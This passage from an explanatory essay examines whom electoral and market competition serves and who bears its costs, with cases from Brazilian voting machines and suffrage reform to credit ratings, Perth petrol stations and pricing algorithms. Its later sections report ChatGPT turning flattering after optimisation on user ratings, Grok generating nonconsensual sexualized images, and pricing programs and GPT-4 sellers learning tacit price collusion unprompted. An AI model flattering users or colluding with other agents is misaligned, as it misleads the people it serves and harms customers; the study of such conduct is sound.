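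Fujiwara also used the line to study state budgets. Suppose that 80 percent of one state's voters live in large municipalities and 20 percent of another's do. The first state gets most of its newly counted votes in 1998, and the second gets most in 2002, when everyone used machines. If the votes change policy, health spending should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and in the second after 2002. Fujiwara found this pattern. A steady difference between rich and poor states could not easily explain it, because the difference would have to change direction between the two elections.

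Health care was a good test because poorer Brazilians relied on the public system, while richer ones often paid for private care. Counting the votes of about a tenth of the electorate raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Among less educated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal check-ups rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. Better educated mothers saw no such change.

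*Free or fair elections?*, a later study of the same machines, found that they also stopped officials from adding false votes to the tally sheets after the polls closed. Politicians may therefore have paid more attention to poor voters partly because they could no longer cheat in the count. Either way, they responded when poor people's votes began to matter. The law had not excluded any of these voters, and nobody had to change their minds about politics.

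### How outsiders got the vote

If people without votes do badly, it is puzzling that existing voters ever extended the vote to them. One explanation is that existing voters and politicians had something to gain. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed a version of this in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), using nineteenth-century Britain as their case.

To illustrate their idea, suppose that ten people can vote and a candidate has 100 to spend on gifts to supporters or on a sewer worth 12 to every resident. Gifts to six voters come to almost 17 each, so the gifts win by six votes to four, even though they average only 10 across all ten voters. If 100 people can vote instead, gifts to a bare majority of 51 come to about 2 each, so the sewer wins. The original ten now get 12 each instead of an average of 10, and the four who got no gifts gain the most.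 Lizzeri and Persico argued that something similar happened as British cities grew and needed sanitation, citing the growth in local public health spending after the reforms.

Politicians can also want new voters for themselves. *Forging the Franchise*, a 2018 book by the political scientist Dawn Teele, argues that politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced strong competition and expected women to help them win, and resisted it when they expected women to hurt their chances. In France, the Radicals in the Senate blocked the reform for years because they feared that women would follow the Catholic Church, and French women did not get the vote until 1944. Teele argues that suffragists also mattered, because a large movement showed politicians what they might gain.

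In both explanations, the outsiders are useful to at least some insiders. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued instead that elites in countries such as Britain and France gave the vote to poorer people to prevent a revolution. On this view, the poor could gain the vote because of the harm they could do, even if they supplied the elite with nothing.

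Acemoglu and Robinson explain why an elite that fears revolution would give the poor the vote rather than only pay them to stay calm. The poor can threaten a revolt only now and then, perhaps during a famine or a slump, and the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Suppose the elite promises the poor 10 a year for twenty years, but the poor expect to be able to threaten a revolt, and so to be paid, in only four of those years. The promise would be worth 200 if kept, but the poor count on only 40. If a revolution would bring them 100 after its costs, they revolt. The vote makes the larger promise more believable because it lets the poor demand the money even in years when they can't threaten a revolt.

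The American South shows the limits of this argument. The right to vote lasts only while someone is willing to enforce it, and white Southern politicians took it back from Black Southerners once the federal government stopped enforcing it. But a payment can usually be stopped without the open fight that taking away the vote generally requires.

In a 2015 article in *Econometrica*, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested whether the threat of revolt helped bring about Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. In 1830 and 1831, between two parliamentary elections, farm labourers in England burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work, in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that supporters of reform won more seats in 1831 where there had been more riots nearby. Only about 344,000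 fairly prosperous people could vote, and most of them had reason to fear the rioters.

Riots did not break out at random, and voters near them may have been unhappy for other reasons. The study controlled for many local conditions but could not rule this out completely. If the fear did matter, the labourers had leverage at a time when machines had reduced farmers' need for them. The courts hanged some of the labourers for using it and sent hundreds to Australia. Voters who feared the labourers allied themselves with the people just above the labourers, and the 1832 Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders. Most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

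The threat of harm and the offer of votes can work together, and neither explains every case. Western American states gave women the vote when there was no prospect of revolution. Black Southerners regained the vote after police beat peaceful marchers at Selma, Alabama, in March 1965 and television showed it to the country. President Johnson soon asked Congress for a voting rights law. Much of the pressure came from Northerners who neither feared the marchers nor needed their votes.

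### Which voters the parties serve

Some voters are more valuable to a party than others. Economists and political scientists often explain this with the idea of a swing group, whose support either party can still win or lose.

Suppose 100 people vote. Forty are loyal to party A, forty are loyal to party B, and the other twenty will support whichever party offers them more. Each party has 100 units to promise and must offer the same amount to everyone in a group. A loyal voter would switch only if the other party offered at least 10 units more than their own.

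If A promises 1 to each of its loyal voters, it has 60 left, or 3 for each swing voter. B can then promise the swing voters 5 each and win by 60 votes to 40. A has to match this, so both parties end up promising everything to the twenty swing voters, and the eighty loyal voters get nothing. Neither party can win over the other's supporters instead, because 100 spread over forty people is only 2.5 each.

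Each party needs its loyal voters, since without them it would have only half the swing group, or ten votes. But a party has to pay only for votes that it might lose. Loyal voters can change this if they are willing to stay at home. If they vote only when their party promises them at least 1 each, the party must spend 40 on them, and the swing voters get 3 each instead of 5. Loyal voters can also get more by being more willing to switch parties. If an advantage of 2 were enough to make them switch, B could take all of A's supporters by promising them 2.5 each.

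Avinash Dixit and John Londregan developed a more general version in 1996, in *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics*. In their model, voters weigh money against their liking for a party, and each group contains people with stronger and weaker attachments. A party compares how many votes it would gain from spending one more dollar on each group. That depends on the share of the group's members who are close to changing their minds and on how much an extra dollar matters to them. The group's size cancels out, because a larger group has more people to persuade but also more people to pay. Poor voters attract more money than rich voters with the same attachments, because a dollar matters more to them.

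Loyal voters can still get more than swing voters if their party is better at delivering benefits to them. Suppose an extra dollar per head would win over 5 percent of a swing group and 2 percent of a loyal one. The party should favour the swing group. But if 70 cents of every dollar meant for the swing group is wasted because the party does not know its neighbourhoods or leaders, the dollar wins over only 1.5 percent of that group, and the party should favour the loyal one. Researchers still disagree about which pattern is more common, but as Cascio and Washington point out, their models all imply that parties should favour people who can vote over people who cannot.

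The political scientist Steven Wilkinson found this logic in how Indian state governments responded to riots between Hindus and Muslims. State governments control the police, and in *Votes and Violence* (2004) he argued that the police can usually stop a riot if the government orders them to. Governments gave that order more reliably when many parties competed and the winners needed Muslim votes, either for themselves or for a coalition partner. Kerala's governments, for instance, often relied on the seats of a Muslim party, whose position was like that of the small party in Simmel's parliament.

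Competition could also cause the violence. Wilkinson found that riots were more likely in towns with close elections. A party that mainly represented upper-caste Hindus could gain from religious conflict, because the conflict might lead other Hindus to vote as Hindus rather than by caste or income. Whether a riot spread depended on whose votes the state government needed. In Gujarat in 2002, the governing Hindu nationalist party did not depend on Muslim voters. More than a thousand people died in riots that year, most of them Muslims, and the party won the next state election.

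Paul Frymer described a less violent failure of competition in *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), a book on Black Americans and the two main parties. He called Black voters a captured group because they vote overwhelmingly for one party and the other makes little effort to win them over, so their own party can take them for granted. Party leaders also believe that courting Black voters will drive away white swing voters, a reason that the small example leaves out. Frymer applied this argument to the Republicans of the late nineteenth century as well as to the modern Democrats, and gave Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign as an example of a Democrat keeping his distance from Black voters.

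Black voters were not always in this position. In 1947 the White House adviser Clark Clifford gave President Truman a memorandum arguing that Black voters in the North could decide the next presidential election. They had moved towards the Democrats only recently, and the Republicans could still hope to win them back. Truman ordered the armed forces to end segregation in July 1948, a few months before the election. He may have had moral reasons too, but the memorandum shows that his party had considered how Black voters could affect the result.

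Wilkinson and Frymer describe minorities of similar size in competitive democracies, roughly one voter in eight or ten. One difference between the cases was the number of parties. Where several parties compete, a minority can often move its votes to another one that wants them, while in a two-party system it has only one alternative. The cases also differed in how much majority voters had to give up to help the minority. They give up little when the police stay on the streets, and most of them probably want order anyway. White voters in the United States were more likely to see civil rights laws or school integration as a loss.

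Frymer's argument seems to conflict with the extra money that Black counties received after 1965, since Black Southerners tended to vote as a bloc. One reason it may not is that Southern Democrats needed their votes. Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, found that the Voting Rights Act led to about 25 years of real two-party competition in the region, in which Democrats relied on Black and white voters together. Democrats could have lost an election if Black voters had stayed home.

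The kind of benefit also mattered, because a governor could send school money to a county without making a speech about it. Cascio and Washington describe politicians who appealed to segregationists in their rhetoric while providing services to Black constituents. Bobby Hill, a Black state representative from Savannah, accepted this arrangement with Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia. He kept supporting Nunn despite Nunn's use of race on the campaign trail, because he trusted him in private and knew that Nunn had to win before he could help.

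## Why does market competition serve customers, and what does it do to everyone else?

Sellers court people who have money, much as politicians court people who have votes. Suppose a village has 100 customers who each buy one loaf of bread a day and would pay up to 5 for it. A loaf costs 2 to bake. A lone baker charges 5 and makes a profit of 300 a day.

Now a second baker opens, with the same bread and the same costs. If both charge 5, they split the customers and earn 150 each. But if one charges 4.90, every customer goes there, and that baker earns 290. The other then gains by charging 4.80. The undercutting continues until the price is barely above 2. The bakers then earn almost nothing beyond their costs, and the customers keep nearly all of the 300.

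The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this argument in 1883, and economists call it Bertrand competition. He was reviewing a book by Antoine Augustin Cournot, who had concluded that the price would approach cost only as the number of sellers grew. Bertrand argued that two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost.

The village reverses the landowner example, with sellers bidding a price down instead of employers bidding a wage up. A customer who leaves one baker can buy the same bread from the other and loses nothing, but the baker loses the whole profit on the sale. In Emerson's terms, each baker depends on customers who depend on neither baker.

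The result also requires that each baker can serve the whole village. If each oven holds only 50 loaves, a baker who cuts the price has no bread for the extra customers, so both charge 5. If each oven holds 70, the price moves in cycles. The bakers undercut each other until the price is about 3.30. Then one of them earns more by going back to 5 and selling to the 30 customers the other can't supply. The other baker raises the price to just under 5, and the undercutting starts again.

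Bertrand's example also depends on the bakers wanting to undercut each other, and real sellers sometimes keep prices up without any agreement. Even so, a few sellers often seem to be enough to keep prices down. In a 1991 study of dentists, plumbers and other trades in small, isolated American towns, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss found that once a town had three to five sellers, another made almost no difference to competition.

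### What customers can't see

Competing sellers try to please whoever chooses between them. A bakery customer chooses the loaf, pays for it and eats it, so pleasing that customer usually means serving them well. Customers can still lose out if they choose without seeing the whole price. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) models such a market, using the example of a printer whose buyers may not think about the cost of ink.

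Suppose a printer costs 100 to make. Half the buyers know that the maker's own ink is overpriced and buy a generic refill at cost. The other half don't think about ink until they need it, and then pay the maker 60 more than it costs to produce. The maker therefore earns an average ink profit of 30 per printer sold. Competition pushes the price of the printer down to 70, where the makers just break even. Excluding the cost of making the ink, the unaware buyers pay 130 for a printer that costs 100 to make, and the aware buyers pay 70.

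An honest maker could charge 100 for the printer, sell ink at cost and advertise that rivals overcharge for ink. But a buyer who understands the advertisement can save more by buying a rival's printer for 70 and using generic ink. The honest maker has paid to educate customers who shop elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It arises only if the add-on has a close substitute. Without generic refills, informed buyers would pay 130 at the rivals, so the honest maker could win them over at 100.

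Competition leaves the makers in this market with no extra profit, but it lowers only the price that buyers look at, and unaware buyers end up paying part of the aware buyers' bill. This is a model, so it shows only that hidden prices can survive competition. There is separate evidence that people overlook costs they can't see. In 2009 the economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported an experiment in a Californian grocery store. When they added the sales tax to some price tags, sales of those products fell by about 8 percent, although customers paid the same at the till.

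### Costs that fall on other people

People who aren't customers have even less protection. Suppose the bakers can switch to a smoky fuel that saves 0.50 a loaf but does 0.80 of harm to people downwind. A baker who switches can undercut the other, who must then switch too or close. The price falls to 1.50, so customers gain 50 a day while the neighbours lose 80. Economists call the smoke an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who has no say in the transaction.

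A single baker would also be tempted by the cheap fuel, because it would add 50 a day to profit, but could refuse it and still earn 300. With two bakers, one who keeps using clean fuel loses all the customers.

Competition might still leave the neighbours worse off if they were also the customers. The smoke from one loaf, spread over 100 people, costs each of them less than 0.01, so every customer still prefers the cheaper bread. When they all buy it, each saves 0.50 but loses 0.80, mostly to smoke from other people's bread, which they can't control.

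Something similar happens when drivers choose who will inspect their cars. New York State requires emissions tests, and licensed private garages carry them out. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. Drivers generally want their cars to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether garages with more rivals passed more cars, using records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

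Garages had good reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars' worth of repairs. Mechanics could also cheat, because the test reads fault codes from the car's computer. They could erase the codes beforehand or plug the reader into a clean car of the same model.

Each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars failed, each extra rival led a garage to pass about one in 100 cars that should have failed. The effect continued up to about the sixth rival, whereas Bresnahan and Reiss had found that competition stopped mattering after three to five sellers.

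Garages might cluster in places where people drive better cars, so Bennett and colleagues accounted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also ran several checks on the explanation:

- Garages that tested only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, had no customers to lose. Having other garages nearby did not make them more lenient.
- Cars built before 2001 could pass with more of their computer's self-checks incomplete, which made it easier to erase the codes and pass. Competition raised pass rates for these cars and had little effect on newer ones.
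- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not raise their pass rates.
- Garages in their first year, which needed to win customers, responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did.

These checks make competition for customers the most plausible explanation, although the researchers observed pass rates, not the cheating itself. Each rival had a small effect, while earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that garages in various places fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Much of the cheating may therefore have had other causes.

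The driver gains a year without expensive repairs. The car's pollutants react in sunlight to form ozone, which aggravates breathing problems, especially in children. The people who breathe it did not choose the garage, and a child with asthma cannot take business away from a garage that cheats.

The fixed price probably made leniency more tempting, because garages had few other ways to attract customers. But competition may encourage cheating even without a fixed price. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers, who set their own prices. The study linked fiercer competition, including a larger number of similar cars for buyers to choose from, with more cheating on emissions.

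### Who pays the credit rating agency

Companies borrow from investors by selling bonds, and rating agencies grade how likely each company is to repay. The company that issues the bond pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Agencies once charged investors instead, but most of them switched in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy for one subscriber to share ratings with others.

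Companies want high credit ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply, while investors want accurate ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, and many officials thought that more competition would improve the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry, so Becker and Milbourn could compare what Moody's and S&P did where Fitch grew faster and where it grew more slowly.

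When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points larger, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. Comparing each company with itself over time gave a smaller estimate, about one in nine, which was less certain statistically. The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was small, companies with low ratings ("speculative") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with higher ratings ("investment grade"), but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

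Becker and Milbourn think the cause was that competition weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. An agency that is strict with a paying client loses some goodwill now but gains trust, which is worthwhile if it expects large profits later. A new competitor reduces those profits. Investors are also slow to discover an inaccurate rating, since many bonds last ten or twenty years.

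Something else in an industry might have both attracted Fitch and raised the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing, which counts against the most obvious explanations. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for industry differences that researchers can't observe directly and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

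If competition serves whoever chooses and pays, a rival with different customers should have a different effect. Egan-Jones is a rating agency that charges investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. S&P's ratings became more responsive to default risk. Presumably S&P had more to lose from an inflated rating when investors could compare it with a stricter one.

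Investors don't always want accuracy, however. Insurance regulators use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against its bonds, so an insurer may like a bond that pays a high return and has a good rating. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022), Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. An insurer's policyholders depend on it staying solvent, but they don't choose the rating agency. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were reliably more accurate. S&P was more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was about as accurate as Egan-Jones or less so.

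### Judges who lived on fees

For centuries, English judges earned much of their income from fees paid by litigants. By about 1600, people could bring ordinary contract and injury claims in any of three royal courts: King's Bench, Common Pleas or Exchequer. Adam Smith thought this rivalry had improved English justice, because each judge tried to offer "the speediest and most effectual remedy" in his own court.

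Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, pointed out that only the plaintiff, the person bringing the case, chose the court. A court that wanted more business therefore had reason to make suing cheap and quick, as Smith said, but also to make it hard for defendants to win.

To test this, Klerman used a 1799 law that put most of the judges on fixed salaries instead of fees. Parliament passed it because of general dissatisfaction with paying officials by fees, so judges' decisions probably did not cause the change. He collected the leading cases on contracts and injuries that three modern books discuss. Plaintiffs won 69 percent of 302 cases before the reform and 57 percent of 203 cases from 1800 to 1872. In the 1830s and 1840s, judges made it nearly impossible for workers to sue an employer over a colleague's negligence, or for consumers to sue a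 manufacturer that had not sold to them directly.

The timing fits the reform less well than those totals suggest. The plaintiffs' share had already fallen to 54 percent in the quarter-century before the reform. Klerman attributes this to nine King's Bench cases from 1790 to 1795, all from one of the three books, but the early fall would also fit a decline with some other cause. He compared all the reported cases from the years just before and after the reform, and the results were inconclusive. This comparison may not be a good test, because if judges favour plaintiffs, defendants with weak cases settle, and the cases that reach judgment can look as balanced as before.

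The law never became extremely one-sided, and Klerman credits Parliament and a fourth court, Chancery, with preventing that. Defendants who were losing in other courts could ask Chancery to step in, which gave Chancery a reason to lean towards defendants.

The result would have been different if both sides had chosen the court. Two merchants signing a contract don't know which of them will later sue, so both would prefer a fair and inexpensive court. Klerman knew of no contracts from the period that named a court, though merchants could and did agree to private arbitration. *Rivalry and superior dispatch*, an article in *Public Choice*, is more favourable to the old system, partly because many areas of law had a lot of both competition and consent.

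Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* that some American judges still want more cases, for reasons such as prestige or benefits to the local economy. They say judges in the Eastern District of Texas attracted patent owners by bending rules and practices in their favour. Jotwell, a website where law professors review recent scholarship, reported that about 28 percent of the country's recent patent suits had gone to that district. In 2017 the Supreme Court narrowed patent owners' choice of court, and patent filings in the Texas district soon fell sharply. Jotwell also describes how the federal court district of Delaware attracted bankruptcies with practices that favoured debtors. Debtors usually file the bankruptcy case and so pick the court.

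### Competition among AI companies

Companies that sell AI models compete for users who can often switch quickly, and prices have fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

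Competition is only part of the reason AI prices have fallen, because better hardware and methods also lowered companies' costs. But competition gives companies a reason to pass those savings on. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests at less than a twentieth of the price. Within two weeks, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users their first reasoning model, though it had already been planning to release that model. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, then its most capable reasoning model, by 80 percent.

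Users clearly gain from cheaper and more capable models, but they can't easily judge everything they get. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People in small trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt something was off. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained publicly. As with the printers, companies were competing on what people noticed at the time, but here the flaw was obvious enough for users to object.

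The effect on people who don't use a product is harder to establish. In AI, competition may have moved risk onto them. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models for dangers, when it had once given them months, and that people involved blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. In the same month, it revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would announce the change and that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

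The harm was easier to see in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. The users got the pictures they asked for, without the consent of the people shown. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors, so its leniency was part of how it competed. xAI limited the feature after regulators in several countries intervened.

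On the other reading, competition has not stopped companies from accepting disadvantages to protect outsiders. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons, though it had not yet established that the model was dangerous enough for its own policy to require them. These safeguards can block legitimate questions from scientists, so some paying customers got a slightly worse product. OpenAI took similar precautions two months later with an assistant that could carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI and Google also kept their rules against sexual images of real people made without their consent, although users sometimes found ways around them.

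The companies may have been protecting their reputations or heading off lawsuits and new laws, and many of their staff worry about these dangers themselves. It is hard to know what they would have done with fewer rivals, because the leading AI companies all compete in much the same market. Bennett and colleagues, by contrast, could compare thousands of garages with different numbers of competitors nearby.

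## When do rivals stop competing and act as one?

The villagers got cheap bread only because the bakers kept undercutting each other. If both bakers hold the price at 5 instead, the villagers lose everything they gained from competition, even though the village still has two bakeries. The landowners held down the worker's wage in much the same way, by hiring together.

Bakers who meet to fix a price break the law in most rich countries, but they may be able to keep prices high without meeting. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals hold back from competing without any spoken or written agreement. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, worked out when such collusion can last.

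Suppose each baker charges 5 as long as the other does, and sells at cost for ever after if the other cuts the price. A baker who charges 4.99 takes every customer and earns almost 300, but only for a day. A baker who stays at 5 earns 150 every day. The choice depends on how much tomorrow's money is worth today. Let δ be that weight, so that 150 tomorrow is worth 150δ now, 150 the day after is worth 150δ², and so on. Staying at 5 is then worth

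150 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 150/(1 − δ)

This is at least 300 when δ is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.6, staying is worth 375 and the price holds. If δ is 0.4, it is worth only 250, so the baker undercuts.

With n bakers, each earns only 300/n by holding the price but could still grab nearly 300 by cutting it. The condition becomes

300/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 300, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is therefore 2/3 for three bakers and 0.8 for five. If the bakers' weight is 0.6, two of them can keep the price at 5, but adding a third would bring it down to cost.

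Real sellers can meet these thresholds easily. A weight of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25 percent per period, and for a baker a period is one day. Even 100 bakers would need a weight of only 0.99, or interest of about 1 percent a day. If patience were all that mattered, the shops on nearly every shopping street would charge monopoly prices.

But meeting the condition means only that rivals could keep a high price once they had settled on it and expected each other to punish a cut. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory is little help in predicting whether an industry will get that far. Larger groups probably find it harder. In laboratory experiments that Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler reported in 2004, pairs of people playing sellers sometimes colluded, but groups of four or more hardly ever did.

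### What makes it easier or harder

Rivals who can respond quickly collude more easily. Suppose a month's delay reduces the value of money to the bakers by a tenth, so that δ is 0.9 per month. If they can change their prices every six months, a baker who undercuts gets six months of extra profit before the other responds. Profits after that have a weight of 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and the bakers keep the price high. If they fix their prices for seven months at a time, the weight falls to 0.48 and undercutting is more profitable.

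Buyers can discourage collusion by placing a few large orders instead of many small ones. Each seller then has more to gain by underbidding, and its rivals must wait longer to retaliate. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among the makers.

Newcomers also make collusion harder. If there is an even chance in any later period that a newcomer will sell at cost, the two bakers have less future profit to protect, and the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Swings in demand have a similar effect, because a baker can steal more customers than usual on a busy day, while the later punishment is no harsher. If demand is 50% above average on busy days and 50% below on quiet ones, the threshold is 0.6.

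Collusion is also harder when rivals can't see each other's prices. A baker who sells nothing one day may not know whether the other cheated or the customers stayed at home. If the bakers ignore every bad day, cheating goes unpunished, so they have to start a price war after each one, even when nobody has cheated. These wars must last longer when the bakers can see less. Publishing prices helps customers find the cheapest seller, but it may also help the sellers collude.

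### Petrol stations in Perth

In 2001, the government of Western Australia set up Fuelwatch, a website that lets drivers compare petrol prices. Every station must submit its next day's price by 2 pm and keep to it for 24 hours. Drivers and rival stations can see the prices that afternoon. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 1.6 million of these prices to track how stations in Perth set prices from 2001 to 2015.

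Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles, as bread prices would for the bakers with small ovens. Stations raised prices by about 11 cents a litre in one day, then cut them a little each day until the next jump. Before 2009, the jumps fell on different days of the week, and a cycle could last from one to five weeks.

BP, the largest retailer with about 22 percent of stations, then began to raise its prices every Wednesday, and the other chains followed on Thursday. In August 2009 Caltex moved its increase to Friday, and all the chains except BP followed. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, which was expensive because its prices were 10 to 15 percent above its rivals' for two days of every week. BP and Caltex then fought a price war in December 2009 and January 2010.

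In one week of March 2010, BP raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead of Wednesday. From the next week, BP led again by raising prices at some of its stations on Wednesdays, and Caltex and the two supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, all raised theirs on Thursdays. Ten weeks later, BP tried waiting until Thursday again, but Coles and Woolworths did not raise their prices until Friday, so BP went back to leading. When BP repeated the test in 2011, they raised their prices on Thursday without waiting for it. By August 2012, BP had stopped leading, and all the big chains raised their prices on the same day, although none of them could see the others' prices before submitting its own. Between these increases, most stations cut prices by exactly 2 cents a day.

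The average margin in Perth, which is the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents after it. Margins also rose in other Australian cities, so the Perth stations' coordination explains only part of the increase. Byrne and de Roos estimated the extra rise in Perth, relative to the other cities, at 1 to 3.49 cents, or 19 to 64 percent, depending on which years they included. They could not rule out secret phone calls, but a chain that had phoned its rivals would have had little need for three years of costly hints.

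This happened in a market where a station that cut its price by 1 percent might sell about 20 percent more petrol. Drivers could choose between several large companies that needed their business, and the government gave drivers the prices in advance. But Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10 to 15 percent of shoppers used the website on a given day, while the chains could watch every station.

A newer study of Melbourne is similar, except that a private company collected the data. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, six large retailers used a platform called Informed Sources to see each other's prices, and margins rose by about 30 percent over seven years.

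Some evidence counts against hiding prices from rivals. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition between petrol retailers weakened after the settlement of a competition case, when one retailer lost its detailed view of rivals' prices and the others kept theirs. They argue that losing this information commits a firm to its own price. It can't respond to each price change it can't see, and its rivals can count on that.

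### Political parties that share the spoils

Political parties can also hold back from competing. In 1995, the political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued that many Western European parties had begun to do so, and called them cartel parties. As parties lost members, they came to rely on public subsidies and state-provided airtime. Losing parties get these too, so losing an election no longer threatens a party's survival. Katz and Mair thought the main parties therefore had less reason to fight over policy and a shared interest in protecting the arrangement. They expected this most in countries such as Austria, Germany and Sweden, where parties had a tradition of cooperating.

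If they were right, voters would be in the position of Perth's drivers. But only some conditions in politics favor collusion. Parties have to make their promises in public, so none can secretly undercut its rivals, which helps collusion. However, elections, like the bulk orders for vaccines, are infrequent and decide a great deal, which makes breaking from the others more tempting.

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt made a similar objection in 2000, arguing that any party in a cartel could win votes by taking up a demand the others ignored, and that newcomers could do the same. Ruud Koole, another critic, objected in 1996 that parties can agree on subsidies for all and still compete hard for office. Subsidies don't always protect the established parties, because they can also fund challengers. In Germany, a party needs only half a percent of the national vote to qualify for public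 money.

Austria illustrates both the thesis and the objection. Its two main parties governed together for much of the period after 1945 and divided public-sector jobs between their supporters. The Freedom Party, which attacked this arrangement, grew from 5 percent of the vote in 1983 to 27 percent in 1999 and joined the government the next year. It also campaigned against immigration, so opposition to the cartel doesn't explain all of its success. Katz and Mair expected cartels to provoke such challengers. If challengers can break in, restraint protects the main parties only for a while. It is also hard to prove that the restraint is collusion, because parties may make similar promises when they face the same debts or court the same voters.

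### Pricing software

Algorithms can also learn to keep prices high. In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had pairs of simple programs set prices in a simulated market. Their method, Q-learning, keeps a running score of what each price has earned in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest score and sometimes tries another. Prices settled well above the competitive level, even though nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price, much as the theory of tacit collusion predicts.

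The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a rival could exploit a firm that relied on one while the program was learning. The result also depends on the programs' design. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion among different language models, cites evidence that prices can end up competitive if the program also learns from what it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

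Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017, which allowed a test outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied places with only two stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that margins rose after both stations adopted the software but not when only one did. The 2020 version of the study estimated the rise at 28 percent, starting about a year after both had adopted. If the software had merely helped each station estimate demand, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained, so the pattern suggests that the programs learned not to undercut each other.

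The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Stations that adopt software may also differ from others, though they tried to correct for this using each chain's overall adoption rate.

### Language models as shopkeepers

Language models don't need a long training period in each market, because they have already been trained on large amounts of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of market as Calvano with two copies of GPT-4 as the sellers. Each copy got plain instructions to maximize its firm's long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, it received both sellers' prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next round and set a price. The instructions did not mention cooperation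 or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

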